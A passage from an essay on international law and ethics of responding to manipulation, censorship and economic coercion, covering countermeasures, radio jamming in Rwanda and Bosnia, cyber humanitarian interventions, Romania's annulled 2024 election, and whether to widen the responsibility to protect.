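States can also regulate companies within their jurisdiction, subject to human rights law. In January 2025, after Meta decided to end its fact-checking programme in the United States, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote that regulating hateful and harmful content online "is not censorship" (Global Issues' *It’s not censorship to stop hateful online content, insists UN rights chief* (2025)), though that is true only of regulation that meets the tests for restricting speech. Some measures avoid this problem because they restrict nobody. The US Holocaust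 Memorial Museum's (USHMM) tools for social media companies include ways to protect civilians' privacy, secure their accounts and direct them to credible information. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, for example, Facebook let people in Afghanistan lock their profiles with one click.

Other countries can help an affected state if it consents. They might send engineers to repair a payment system or mediators to calm a dispute. *Developing Cyber Peacekeeping* (2018) proposes that UN peacekeepers observe and report attacks on computer networks. If an attack threatened to poison a water supply, they would warn the network's owner and help stop the attack. *An Introduction to Cyber Peacekeeping* (2017) calls R2P a questionable basis for such missions, but does not rule it out when an attack on a dam, water supply or air traffic control system could kill many civilians.

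Even if the government is the perpetrator, outsiders can offer food or money to the people it has cut off. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that strictly humanitarian aid is not prohibited intervention, provided the giver does not discriminate. Aid workers may still need the government's permission to enter.

Restoring connections is legally harder. In September 2022, during protests in Iran, the United States widened an exemption from its sanctions to let companies offer Iranians more communications software. This was plainly lawful because it only relaxed American restrictions. Satellite internet, however, needs a licence from the country where people use it. In 2023, a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, upheld Iran's complaint that Starlink was operating there without permission. The right to receive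 information applies across borders, but it does not clearly override these licensing rules. Users may also face arrest, so a provider should tell them how the authorities could detect a terminal.

Governments can refuse to export surveillance tools, and companies can stop serving customers who break their terms. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the data to another provider. Cutting off a customer is therefore more effective if competitors agree not to serve it.

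### Sanctions and countermeasures

A state can express disapproval by expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid, if no treaty forbids it. It can also freeze the assets of responsible officials and refuse them entry. In November 2019, the United States sanctioned Iran's communications minister over that month's internet shutdown.

Sanctions on named people are usually preferable to sanctions on a whole economy, which researchers have linked to many deaths. But sanctions imposed on someone by mistake can ruin an innocent person. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the EU's highest court annulled a freeze on a man's assets because he had not received the evidence against him or a fair chance to answer it. A government that sanctions someone should give its reasons, allow an appeal, and let the person pay for food, rent and medicine in the meantime.

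Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Van Benthem and Tams (2024), in *Regulating Ransomware Through International Law*, examine how to hold states accountable for ransomware attacks. The general conditions come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001:

- The other state must be responsible for a breach of international law.
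- The aim must be to make it stop and repair the damage, and not to punish it.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The injured state must normally demand an end to the breach and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect itself.
- The measure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

Suppose foreign operatives freeze a country's pensions to make it leave an alliance. The injured state could disable the servers they are using, even if this would normally violate the other state's sovereignty. It could not freeze the other country's pensions in return, because that would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

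The legality of countermeasures is less certain when a government harms only its own people, because no other state is directly injured. The International Law Commission left open whether other states may act on the victims' behalf. In 2019, Estonia argued that states may take countermeasures to support another state injured by a cyber operation, while France rejected collective countermeasures.

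### The Security Council and the use of force

The Security Council can impose binding measures if it finds a threat to international peace. Article 41 of the UN Charter covers measures without force, including sanctions and the interruption of "radio, and other means of communication". The Council could therefore order states to cut off a station that incites killing. Article 42 lets it authorise force. The Council can also act on threats outside the four crimes that R2P covers. A decision needs votes in favour from at least nine of the 15 members and no veto from a permanent member.

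Without the Council's approval, a state may use force against another only in self-defence against an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice limited armed attacks to the gravest uses of force and held that supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. A false story, a stopped benefit or a blocked website is much further from an armed attack than supplying weapons is. A cyber operation could qualify if its effects resembled those of a bombing, for example if it made airliners crash. But a government that harms its own population has not attacked another state, so other states cannot claim self-defence.

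This rule is meant to stop each government from deciding alone when another's conduct justifies war. It can seem harsh, since a censored epidemic may kill more people than a border raid, but claims of mass harm are easy to invent. Russia said in February 2022 that it was invading Ukraine to stop a genocide in the Donbas region, and the International Court of Justice said the next month that it had seen no evidence of one.

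Britain is among the few states that claim a right to use force in a humanitarian emergency without Security Council authorisation. But even Britain requires convincing evidence of extreme, large-scale distress that needs urgent relief, and no practicable alternative to force. Most manipulation, economic coercion and censorship would not meet those conditions either.

### Metzl's case for jamming Rwandan radio

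Information intervention is outside action against media or networks driving mass violence. Jamie Metzl, a former UN human rights officer, introduced the term in 1997. As Price (2000) recounts in *Information Intervention*, Metzl proposed a UN unit that would monitor dangerous broadcasts, air messages of peace and, in extreme cases, jam radio and television. He wanted an option between a large military intervention and a symbolic protest.

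His main example was the Rwandan hate station RTLM. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997) describes how, on May 3, 1994, the US Committee for Refugees asked the American government to jam the station. Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the secretary of state on June 1. The US Air Force had six planes, known as Commando Solo, that could jam a station and broadcast other messages on its frequency. But a Pentagon official advised that jamming would be ineffective and expensive, at about $8,500 per flight hour. Officials also raised legal objections based on telecommunications treaties and freedom of expression.

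Zehle (2004) explains that Metzl traced this legal caution to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union jammed Western stations and the United States defended the free flow of information across borders. Metzl questioned whether the same interpretation was appropriate afterward. His argument was strong because the Genocide Convention already made direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, and a binding Security Council decision would have taken priority over states' duties under telecommunications treaties.

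It is less clear how many lives jamming would have saved. By Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, even complete jamming from the first day might have prevented only about 10 percent of the violence, and Straus's research suggests a smaller effect. By May 3, the killing had gone on for almost four weeks. But RTLM also named people for killers to find. Metzl describes a journalist who heard his name on the air, begged the station to retract it, and survived after it did. Silencing RTLM could have saved some people in his position even if it changed no one's beliefs, and the flights would have been cheap compared with almost any other military operation.

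The evidence for broadcasting other messages is better. In a 2020 study, Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes examined radio messages that encouraged members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to desert. Using a method like Yanagizawa-Drott's, they found that the messages increased desertions and reduced deaths and attacks on civilians. Many of these fighters had been abducted as children and may have wanted to leave, so such messages might not work on willing killers.

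### Bosnia and Kosovo

NATO tried a more forceful version in Bosnia. A 1995 peace agreement had ended the war, but hardliners in the town of Pale continued to use Serb Radio and Television (SRT) to broadcast nationalist propaganda. In May 1997, the governments overseeing the peace declared that the High Representative, the international official in charge of civilian matters, could suspend any media outlet in "persistent and blatant contravention" of the agreement's letter or spirit. Bosnia's elected officials did not have to sign this declaration.

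That August, SRT compared NATO-led troops to Nazis. It later distorted a press conference by Louise Arbour, the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor, and in early October the troops seized four of its transmitters. Within about two weeks, the station was broadcasting again from specially equipped military vehicles. NATO sent a Commando Solo plane to jam it. By the end of the month, viewers in eastern Bosnia could receive only a rival Serb station, by satellite. In November the hardliners opened another broadcasting centre, which NATO left alone because the centre did not interfere with the rival station. The troops kept the transmitters until April 1998.

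The operation weakened the hardliners' control of television, but nobody has shown how much violence it prevented. Price finds a legal basis in the peace agreement, because the parties had consented to an international presence with broad powers. He is more critical of how officials used those powers. The word "spirit" gave them enormous discretion, and the station had no formal hearing or independent review. The seizure was also partly an intervention in domestic politics, because the immediate dispute was between two Serb factions and Western governments supported one of them in an approaching election. Officials later created a media commission to license broadcasters under more detailed rules. Price regards this as potentially more radical than seizing transmitters, because it reshaped the whole broadcasting system.

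In Kosovo, outsiders used both force and regulation. NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade in April 1999, killing 16 people. A committee set up by the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor later wrote that the attack could be lawful if it aimed to disrupt military communications, but that propaganda alone would probably not have made the station a lawful target. The same legal question would arise if a state treated a social media company's servers as a military target because of what people post.

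After the war, the Security Council placed Kosovo under UN administration. In 2000, the newspaper *Dita* published personal details of a Serb who worked for the UN and accused him of war crimes. He was found dead a few weeks later. The UN closed the paper for eight days, then banned the publication of personal details that could seriously endanger someone's life. This narrow rule would cover the shopkeepers' addresses in the earlier example of the poisoning rumour. But regulation did not stop broadcasters from reporting without proof, in March 2004, that Serbs had caused several Albanian children to drown, and 19 people died in the riots that followed.

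### Information intervention on social media

Unlike a broadcaster with a few transmitters, a social media platform carries millions of voices, most of them unconnected to the violence, so blocking it would silence victims along with perpetrators. De Gregorio and Stremlau (2021), in *Information Interventions and Social Media*, therefore propose that intervention focus on how companies moderate content. Regional or international organisations would set up Information Intervention Councils to guide these decisions through a fixed procedure. The councils would aim to address online hate before it led to genocide or ethnic cleansing, without interfering disproportionately with human rights and state sovereignty.

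Such a council could have helped the Rohingya by telling Facebook which accounts were dangerous and checking whether it acted. It might also make intervention depend less on the politics of one powerful government. De Gregorio and Stremlau accept that it would be hard to include everyone affected, to respond to rapid escalation, and to make the guidelines effective.

A council with government members could also make demands for censorship look respectable, while one without them might have little influence. Companies can also refuse to cooperate, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Perils of Loosening Hate Speech Protections* (2025) describes how some of the largest platforms are retreating from content moderation. The proposal is more promising if the council can only recommend narrow measures and must publish its reasons, but the council would then depend on national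 regulators to enforce its recommendations.

### Cyber humanitarian interventions

The political theorist Rhiannon Neilsen has proposed operations that directly disrupt the means and motives of potential perpetrators of atrocities. She calls these "cyber humanitarian interventions" in *Algorithms & Atrocities*. According to ELAC's *Rhiannon Neilsen*, a University of Oxford profile, her doctoral research also covered political advertising and computational propaganda, the use of automated tools to spread messages online.

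Neilsen, in *Cyber Intelligence and Influence* (2023), defends one kind of operation in detail. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency breaks into the network of a government that is building extermination camps. The agency alters the blueprints, cancels orders for materials, and sends slightly changed orders from an officer's email account so that troops go to the wrong place. Officials trust the files because they come from their own system.

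She thinks this could be more effective than publishing the stolen plans, which would alert the perpetrators. It mainly deceives people who are already involved in the crime, and it does less harm and costs less than broad sanctions or an invasion. She sets five conditions:

1. The operation must seem likely to prevent violence without demanding an unreasonable sacrifice from the agents involved.
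2. It must distinguish between perpetrators and other people.
3. It must do less harm than traditional measures such as severe sanctions or armed intervention.
4. It must not impersonate the head of state.
5. It must at least gain time for other protective measures or for perpetrators to reconsider.

The fourth condition rules out using AI to fake a video of a leader ordering an end to the killing. Soldiers might stop for a few hours, but once they learned the video was fake, they might ignore a real ceasefire order from that leader, who is the only person able to stop the killing everywhere.

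Neilsen also notes that perpetrators who discover the deception might kill faster because they think they have little time. An allied intelligence agency might also find the false data and base a rescue on it. She suggests telling allies which systems may contain altered information, even though this increases the risk of a leak.

There is little evidence that the method works. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States sent emails through the Iraqi defence ministry's own network, urging officers to give up. Many reportedly complied, but they also knew that a much stronger army was about to attack. In 2023, Ukrainian hackers tricked a Russian colonel's wife into organising a photo shoot that helped to identify pilots. Neither operation was meant to stop an atrocity in progress. In *The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response*, Sandvik and Raymond (2017) found little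 evidence for the broader claim that digital tools protect people during atrocities, and warned that such tools could expose civilians to new dangers.

Jan Kallberg, writing for CEPA, a foreign policy institute, supports a more limited operation, in which foreign agencies enter a state's systems to collect evidence of war crimes. He argues that this cannot reasonably be an act of war because it causes no damage. He may be right, but governments such as France hold that an intrusion can violate sovereignty without being an act of war. Altering military orders is legally riskier still. Without the Security Council's approval, the agency's government would probably have to defend it as a countermeasure on behalf of another country's people, and the law on such countermeasures is unsettled.

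A response is easier to abuse when it targets the public instead of a camp's construction office. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that a state may sometimes subvert a foreign election to protect human rights. Leveringhaus (2021) raises several objections in *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*. Voters would probably ignore a message if they knew it came from a foreign power, so the state would have to hide its role, and its own citizens could not hold it to account. If voters discovered the deception, they might lose trust in the election and turn to violence. Other states could run competing campaigns. The interfering state would also have to predict what a candidate would do in office. A state interfering in South Africa's 1994 election might have misjudged Nelson Mandela because of radicals in his party.

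Democracies can misuse covert influence too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discourage Filipinos from trusting a Chinese vaccine. An agency with a permanent programme of humanitarian deception could use the same staff and software for ordinary rivalry with other states. Neilsen's narrow argument for deception is morally persuasive when the evidence of an atrocity is strong and only its organisers would be deceived. It offers no comparable justification for deceiving a whole population, a question she leaves for later research.

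### Romania's annulled election

Protecting people from manipulation can also deprive them of their vote. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, came first in Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024. On December 2, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Four days later, with the run-off due that weekend, it unanimously annulled the whole election, in which more than nine million people had voted.

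In between, the president had declassified intelligence documents. Euronews reports that the intelligence services described a network, mainly on TikTok, that had been almost inactive since 2016 and became very busy two weeks before the vote. They also alleged that one supporter had spent almost €1 million on the campaign, although Georgescu declared no spending. They thought a state was probably behind the operation and noted similarities to a Russian campaign in Ukraine, but did not directly accuse Russia. Both remaining candidates, Georgescu and his pro-European opponent Elena Lasconi, condemned the annulment.

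Later evidence has not settled who was responsible. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that TikTok found a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and a nationalist party through mass comments. But TikTok told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for him, according to a US House of Representatives committee report described in Dima's *Comisia Europeană* (2026). In the same report, the committee accused the Commission of pressing platforms to censor political speech. In December 2024, a Romanian investigative outlet reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

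The official explanation has also shifted. In February 2026, President Nicușor Dan said the annulment had protected the constitutional order from an "asymmetric threat" and was based on security service assessments. Later that year, Fakti's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* quoted him as saying that Russian influence had nothing to do with the annulment. He pointed to opaque funding, unlabelled advertising and abuse of social media.

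The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, reviewed the general law but did not judge the facts of the Romanian case. In *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025), it stressed that a court may annul an election only if, among other conditions, the irregularities were serious enough that they may have affected the result and the parties have a chance to present their views. The commission also warned against relying solely on classified intelligence, which the public cannot check.

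Others have applied these standards to Romania's annulment of its presidential election. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment violated several of them. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* reports that the court breached most of them. Brussels Signal's *Council of Europe legal body casts doubt on Romanian election annulment* (2025) quotes Gabriel Elefteriu, of the Council on Geostrategy, who found no concrete evidence in the published documents that Russia had interfered.

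The annulment was very hard to justify on the published evidence. Hidden campaign spending is a serious violation even if no foreign state is involved, and a court does not need an exact count of changed votes. But the number of fake accounts is weak evidence of how many people they persuaded, and the judges cancelled every vote, including those of people who had never opened TikTok. Removing the network and requiring honest labels before the vote would have been much less damaging. Dan won Romania's new election in May 2025, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu.

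Regulators have moved slowly. The European Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok under the Digital Services Act in December 2024. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the inquiry covers how the platform recommends content, handles political advertising and detects coordinated accounts. Digi24's *România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* reports that it may end in late 2026 or early 2027. A government that cannot get a platform to act before an election is more likely to consider drastic measures afterwards.

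### Laws against false news

Some governments have laws that directly punish false statements. *Sidestepping the Disinformation Dilemma* describes leaders who have used these laws, along with internet shutdowns and powers to remove posts, as a pretext to suppress dissent. In March 2022, Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its armed forces. That July, a court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, to seven years for criticising the invasion of Ukraine at a council meeting.

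Milder laws can also favour the government. A 2019 law in Singapore lets a minister order someone to publish a correction beside a statement the minister considers false. Such an order is much better than imprisonment, and the original statement can stay up, but the person generally has to comply before a court reviews the order. Ministers first used the law against an opposition politician who had questioned the government's influence over state investment companies.

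Vaguely worded rules are easier to abuse. The United Nations' *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* notes that governments have not agreed on definitions of terms such as disinformation, though it still urges them to act. Governments can act more safely by prohibiting specific conduct, such as impersonating an election office, publishing people's addresses for a mob, or hiding who paid for an advertisement. A judge can decide whether someone did these things without ruling on what is true about a war or an economic policy.

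### The tests for restricting speech

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must pass three tests. Justitia's *A framework of first reference* (2021) recommends that platforms use the same human rights principles when they moderate hate speech and disinformation.

- Legality means that a law states clearly what is forbidden and who can enforce it. A ban on "harmful information" fails because nobody can know in advance what it covers.
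- Necessity means that the restriction serves a permitted aim, such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and that no milder measure would work. Avoiding embarrassment to the government is not a permitted aim.
- Proportionality means that the restriction is no wider than it needs to be and that its benefits outweigh its harm to expression.

Suppose 40 posts give the addresses of a minority's shops and urge people to attack that night. A law against inciting violence satisfies the legality requirement. Removing the posts is necessary because police cannot guard every shop in time, and it is proportionate because it affects only those posts. Blocking the whole platform for 10 million users would be disproportionate and would prevent the shopkeepers from using it to call for help.

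Governments should add three safeguards, especially if they act in a hurry. The first is a time limit. An order might lapse after 72 hours unless a judge renews it on new evidence. Such limits can be weak in practice. In July 2022, the EU's General Court upheld the EU's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, partly because it was temporary and reversible, but governments have repeatedly extended it.

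Another safeguard is review by someone who does not answer to the officials giving the orders. If there is no time for a hearing beforehand, a court should hold one within days and be able to restore the speech and compensate people. Finally, the government should publish its evidence, the text of each order and the number of accounts affected. It may withhold details that would expose a source, but an independent judge should see them. If the operation is covert and abroad, the government may have to delay publication until it can no longer endanger anyone. In the meantime, a parliamentary committee should have access to the full record.

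### Matching responses to harms

The table assumes that no armed attack has taken place and that the Security Council has not authorised further measures. A response listed as open must still meet the conditions above.

| Harm | Open | Doubtful | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign manipulation of an election | Exposing accounts, correcting false claims, labelling advertisements, targeted sanctions | Countermeasures, unless the campaign clearly breaks international law; annulling the vote | Vague false-news laws; force |
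| Manipulation that incites violence | Police protection, removing specific posts, suspending accounts, peace broadcasting | Jamming a foreign station or altering perpetrators' data without consent | Shutting down all communications; force |
| Economic coercion by a government against its own people | Humanitarian aid, limits on exports and model access, targeted sanctions | Countermeasures by states that are not directly injured; broad sanctions | Measures that deliberately deprive the same people of food or medicine; force |
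| Economic coercion by a foreign state | Negotiation, trade complaints, lawful trade restrictions; countermeasures if the coercion is unlawful | Countermeasures by other states on the victim's behalf | Cutting off the other population's essential benefits; force |
| Information control | Foreign broadcasting, tools to get around blocks, eased sanctions on communications software, targeted sanctions on officials | Satellite internet without a licence; hacking a network to restore access | Bombing or seizing communications facilities |
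| Any of the three as part of an atrocity crime | The responses above, with urgent diplomacy and a request for Security Council action | Cyber humanitarian intervention; collective countermeasures | Force without the Council's approval, despite the minority view that allows it in extreme emergencies |

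## Whether to widen the responsibility to protect beyond the four crimes

Some of the gravest harms in the earlier examples fall outside R2P because they involve none of the four crimes. In one example, faulty software cuts off 40,000 families and 12 people die; in another, a government spends ten years filtering what 50 million people can read. Human rights law covers much of this, but other countries can do little under it when a government ignores its obligations. Extending R2P to such harms would give outsiders a recognised reason to get involved. People have proposed extending it to disasters, disease and climate change, but states have not adopted any of these proposals.

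### Earlier attempts

The 2001 commission started from a broader idea than the one states later accepted. In their report, published by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the commissioners reserved military force for "serious and irreparable harm" to human beings, which they limited to large-scale loss of life and ethnic cleansing. They thought the threshold for political, economic and judicial measures could be lower, but did not say how low. In their view, a military coup against an elected government could justify sanctions, but not an invasion to protect the population. So even this broader version of R2P did not treat the loss of political freedom as grounds for military force.

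States narrowed the responsibility to protect (R2P) in 2005 because many of them feared the strongest military powers. Edward Luck, then the UN Secretary-General's adviser on R2P, explains in *The United Nations and the Responsibility to Protect* (2008) that these governments insisted on the four crimes so that nobody could use a vaguer humanitarian cause to justify intervening. Some supporters of "human security", the idea that policy should protect individuals from every serious threat, including poverty and disease, called the result "R2P-lite" because they were disappointed by the conditions on international action. But the narrowing succeeded, since more than 150 leaders accepted the text. Ramesh Thakur, who served on the 2001 commission whose wording the leaders changed, says in *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* (2024) that the narrowing also made R2P clearer by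 tying it to existing international crimes.

The first serious test came in May 2008, when Cyclone Nargis killed more than 130,000 people in Myanmar and the military government stalled offers of foreign aid. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, cited R2P and proposed that the Security Council authorise aid deliveries and impose them on the government. Evans (2009) recounts why the proposal failed in *The Responsibility to Protect in Environmental Emergencies*. Diplomats feared that a threat would end any cooperation the generals might still offer. The proposal also confirmed opponents' suspicion that R2P would lead to military intervention in matters unrelated to atrocities. Air drops might have achieved little without relief workers on the ground, and could have started a fight with the army. The generals eventually let in substantial aid, mainly through Asian intermediaries.

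Kouchner and others later made a different argument that did not require widening R2P. They said that if the generals had kept refusing aid while people died in large numbers, the refusal might itself have been a crime against humanity, such as extermination. Evans found this plausible because he thought the Rome Statute's definition of intent was broad enough to include recklessness, meaning that a person knows a result is likely and carries on regardless. Judges at the International Criminal Court have since read the definition more strictly, requiring the person to be nearly certain of the result. This makes the argument harder to use against a ministry that leaves a faulty benefits system running, because officials would have to be nearly certain that people would die.

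In a speech in Berlin two months after the cyclone, Ban Ki-moon set out a narrow reading of R2P, warning that covering calamities other than the four crimes would stretch the idea "beyond recognition or operational utility" (Ban, 2008, *Address at event on "Responsible Sovereignty"*). He repeated this reading in his 2009 report, and it has held since.

Cribbs (2013) still argued that R2P should cover people whose governments deny them HIV/AIDS drugs without justification. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the South African government's slowness to provide antiretroviral drugs between 2000 and 2005 had caused more than 330,000 deaths. But campaigners there made progress using the right to health rather than R2P. In 2002 they persuaded the Constitutional Court that this right obliged the government to provide a drug that helps to stop mothers from passing HIV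 to their babies.

The debate over climate change followed a similar course. Lloyd Axworthy, a former Canadian foreign minister, and Allan Rock, a former Canadian ambassador to the UN, argued that the principles behind R2P could apply to other global problems. In their view, each state responds first, other states help it, and nobody accepts one state's refusal to act as final. Evans found some of this persuasive but noted that they had conceded in a footnote that applying R2P itself to other problems would damage it. Some advocates then made the more modest claim that climate change is a "threat multiplier" that makes atrocities more likely. E-International Relations' *Is Climate Change a Threat Multiplier?* objects that this label could obscure better ways of dealing with climate change. Campaigners have since won their main legal victories under human rights and environmental law, in the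 *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment and the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion.

COVID-19 did not lead states to widen R2P either. In July 2020 the Security Council used its existing powers under the UN Charter to call for a worldwide ceasefire, on the ground that the pandemic could endanger international peace and security. People who wanted to hold a government responsible for deaths mostly tried to fit its conduct into the existing crimes. In October 2021, for example, a Brazilian Senate inquiry recommended charging President Jair Bolsonaro with crimes against humanity over his handling of the pandemic.

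These proposals failed mainly because governments feared what else a wider R2P might permit. Victims could also sometimes get help under another body of law, which made a wider R2P less necessary. Anyone who wants to add AI-enabled harms has to explain why these two reasons don't apply in the same way. None of the earlier proposals failed because the harm was too small, since AIDS and COVID-19 have each killed far more people than most massacres.

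### Shue's argument for subsistence and liberty

The best argument for widening comes from the philosopher Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about American foreign policy published 25 years before states adopted R2P. Shue holds that people have a moral right to something only if they can justifiably demand that society guarantee their actual enjoyment of it against standard threats, meaning common and serious threats that society can do something about. A law that lets everyone vote is not enough if gangs beat people outside polling stations and the police stay away.

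A right is basic, for Shue, if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. He identifies basic rights in three steps:

1. Everyone has a right to something, such as freedom of assembly.
2. Nobody can enjoy that thing as a right without certain other things, such as physical security.
3. Everyone therefore has a right to those other things as well.

The same reasoning applies to subsistence. Nickel's *Poverty and rights* quotes Shue's definition, which includes clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. A starving person cannot exercise freedom of assembly, and a person whose food depends on an official's goodwill may have to give up any right the official dislikes. Shue adds some liberties to the list, including political participation and freedom of movement. People without a say in how their country is run have food and safety only as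 long as their rulers choose to provide them. He therefore rejects the theory that poor countries may have to repress their people to feed them.

If subsistence and participation are as basic as physical security, it seems arbitrary for a commitment to protect populations to cover only atrocities. The argument fits economic coercion best, because a government that stops benefits until people sign a loyalty pledge is using their subsistence to control their other choices. It also fits information control, because people cannot take part in politics if they cannot find out what their government is doing. It fits manipulation less well, because only some manipulation keeps people from taking part. A false polling date can make a voter miss the election, but someone who believes an invented story about a candidate can still vote.

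AI could also add to the list of standard threats. In 1980 few governments could have identified a million critics and stopped all their payments in a day. If that becomes common and can be prevented, then on Shue's reasoning society has to guard against it, as it does against assault.

But Shue's argument establishes that people have these rights, not that R2P is the right way to protect them. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, contends that the argument implies a duty to set up a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that follow from the same argument. One reply is that courts, aid agencies and treaties can together guarantee a right without a world government. The worry about coercion is still relevant to R2P, which can involve force.

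The argument would also extend R2P too far. UN agencies estimated that about 673 million people were hungry in 2024. If R2P applied to every serious failure to meet basic needs, it would cover dozens of countries, most of them poor and few of them guilty of any crime. Supporters could limit it to deliberate deprivation, but this would exclude the families cut off by faulty software, whom a wider R2P is supposed to help.

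### Whether lasting control can be worse than violence

Another argument for widening is that permanent control of a population may be worse than an episode of killing. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an inescapable worldwide dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that earlier totalitarian governments did not last because their leaders died and were replaced by people with less conviction, and because their citizens could see that life was better abroad. He warned that new technology, including better surveillance, could make such governments more stable.

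One way to compare the two countries described earlier, each with 50 million people, is to count the years of life affected. In the first, police kill 2,000 protesters during a week-long blackout. If each would have lived another 40 years, the killings took away 80,000 years of life. In the second, the government filters information for ten years, which affects 500 million years of life. The two harms are equal if a year under filtering is worth 0.016 percent less than a year without it, or about an hour and a half of life per year. Most people who value free information would put the loss higher.

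Adding up small losses across a population could also rank traffic jams above massacres. T. M. Scanlon describes a worker trapped in a television station during a World Cup match, who will suffer painful electric shocks for an hour unless someone interrupts the broadcast. Most people think the engineers should interrupt it, however many millions are watching. If this is right, an assessor can't add up the small losses from filtering to show that it is worse than killing. But filtering harms some people much more than others. A critic who spends ten years in prison, or a patient who dies because censors removed a health warning, has suffered a great loss, and it is better to count these people than to average the losses across the population.

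It is also hard to know in advance that control will last, and unlike death, even long-lasting control may end. East Germany's ruling party had governed for 40 years with one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history, yet it lost power within months in 1989. AI may make such a collapse less likely, as the research on facial recognition and protest in China suggests, but nobody can yet say by how much.

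The argument therefore supports acting early more than acting forcefully. If control becomes harder to reverse as a government buys better surveillance tools, other countries should stop selling those tools before the system is complete, which they can do without R2P. An invasion ten years later would kill many people to end a kind of control that might have ended without it.

### The risk to the existing consensus

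Evans gives the main political argument against widening, that R2P will protect nobody if it is about protecting "everybody from everything". In 2009 some states already had "buyers' remorse" about the 2005 agreement, and some people worried that an upcoming General Assembly debate would reopen and weaken it. Evans thought this worry somewhat overstated, but still took it as a reason for supporters to be clear about R2P's limits. A proposal to add AI-enabled harms would certainly reopen the agreement. China would have to accept that the new commitment might cover its censorship, and the United States that it might cover its technology companies and sanctions.

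One reply to Evans is that the consensus is no longer strong enough to be worth protecting. In May 2021 the General Assembly voted to discuss R2P every year, but 15 states, including China and Russia, voted against and 28 abstained. Jarvis (2025), in *Failure through Consensus Building*, describes the remaining consensus as "thin". States readily endorse a government's duty to its own people and the idea of outside assistance, but increasingly contest collective action against a government that fails. This weakens Evans's argument, since widening R2P cannot destroy a unanimity that no longer exists. But if 15 states opposed even an annual discussion of the four crimes, a longer list seems unlikely to win wider support.

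### Pretexts for intervention and censorship

Weaker states fear that stronger ones will misuse a broad R2P, and the intervention in Libya increased this fear. Thakur reports that Hardeep Singh Puri, India's ambassador to the UN in 2011, believed the resolution authorising force might have failed if its text had mentioned regime change. NATO then pursued regime change anyway. Russia and China later refused to cooperate on robust resolutions against the Syrian government.

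The dispute returned in 2026, when an essay in *The New York Times* linked the American and Israeli war against Iran to R2P. In *The responsibility to protect* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday, who runs the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, reply that the American government had justified the war mainly as self-defence, not as protection for Iranians. They add that R2P creates no new exceptions to international law and concerns four specific crimes rather than vague humanitarian concerns.

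Their defence depends on R2P staying narrow. If it also covered mass manipulation, a government that wanted to attack a rival could cite the rival's television channels and fake accounts, which are much easier to find than evidence of genocide. Supporters of widening R2P can correctly reply that this would not make any new war lawful, because only the Security Council can authorise force under it. But a pretext can win public support for a war even if the war is illegal.

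Ban instead thought the UN could best discourage misuse of R2P by fully developing its own strategy, standards and procedures for it, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect, 2009* (2009). This is good advice for crimes that already have legal definitions, but for manipulation, states would first have to agree on what the standards should protect people from.

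Governments would be more likely to abuse a wider R2P to justify censorship at home than to justify war. R2P gives each government the first duty to protect its own population, so a government that had promised the UN to protect people from manipulation could present a ban on foreign news as keeping that promise. Many governments already use false-news laws to present censorship as protection, and a wider R2P would give them a more respectable justification.

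### Vague harms and weaker action on killing

Three of the four crimes have detailed legal definitions that judges have applied to real cases for decades. This would be hard to reproduce for mass manipulation, which has no comparable definition. Even the EU's fairly precise ban on manipulative AI requires someone to decide whether a person would otherwise have chosen differently. That is difficult for a regulator with access to a company's records, and much harder for diplomats who have to decide within days.

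Supporters can point out that the existing crimes also have unclear boundaries. "Other inhumane acts" is an open category, and judges have made it usable by comparing new cases with the listed acts. States could define economic coercion fairly well in the same way, for example as deliberately cutting off food, medicine or income from a large part of a population. This argument works well for economic coercion and complete communications blackouts, but less well for manipulation, because officials would still have to distinguish deception from ordinary politics.

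Opponents also fear that a wider R2P would distract from mass killing. Singer and Pawnday argue that the problem today is the failure to act together in places such as Gaza, Sudan and Myanmar, not excessive intervention. If governments already respond selectively to massacres, a wider R2P would give them more ways to look active while avoiding the hardest cases.

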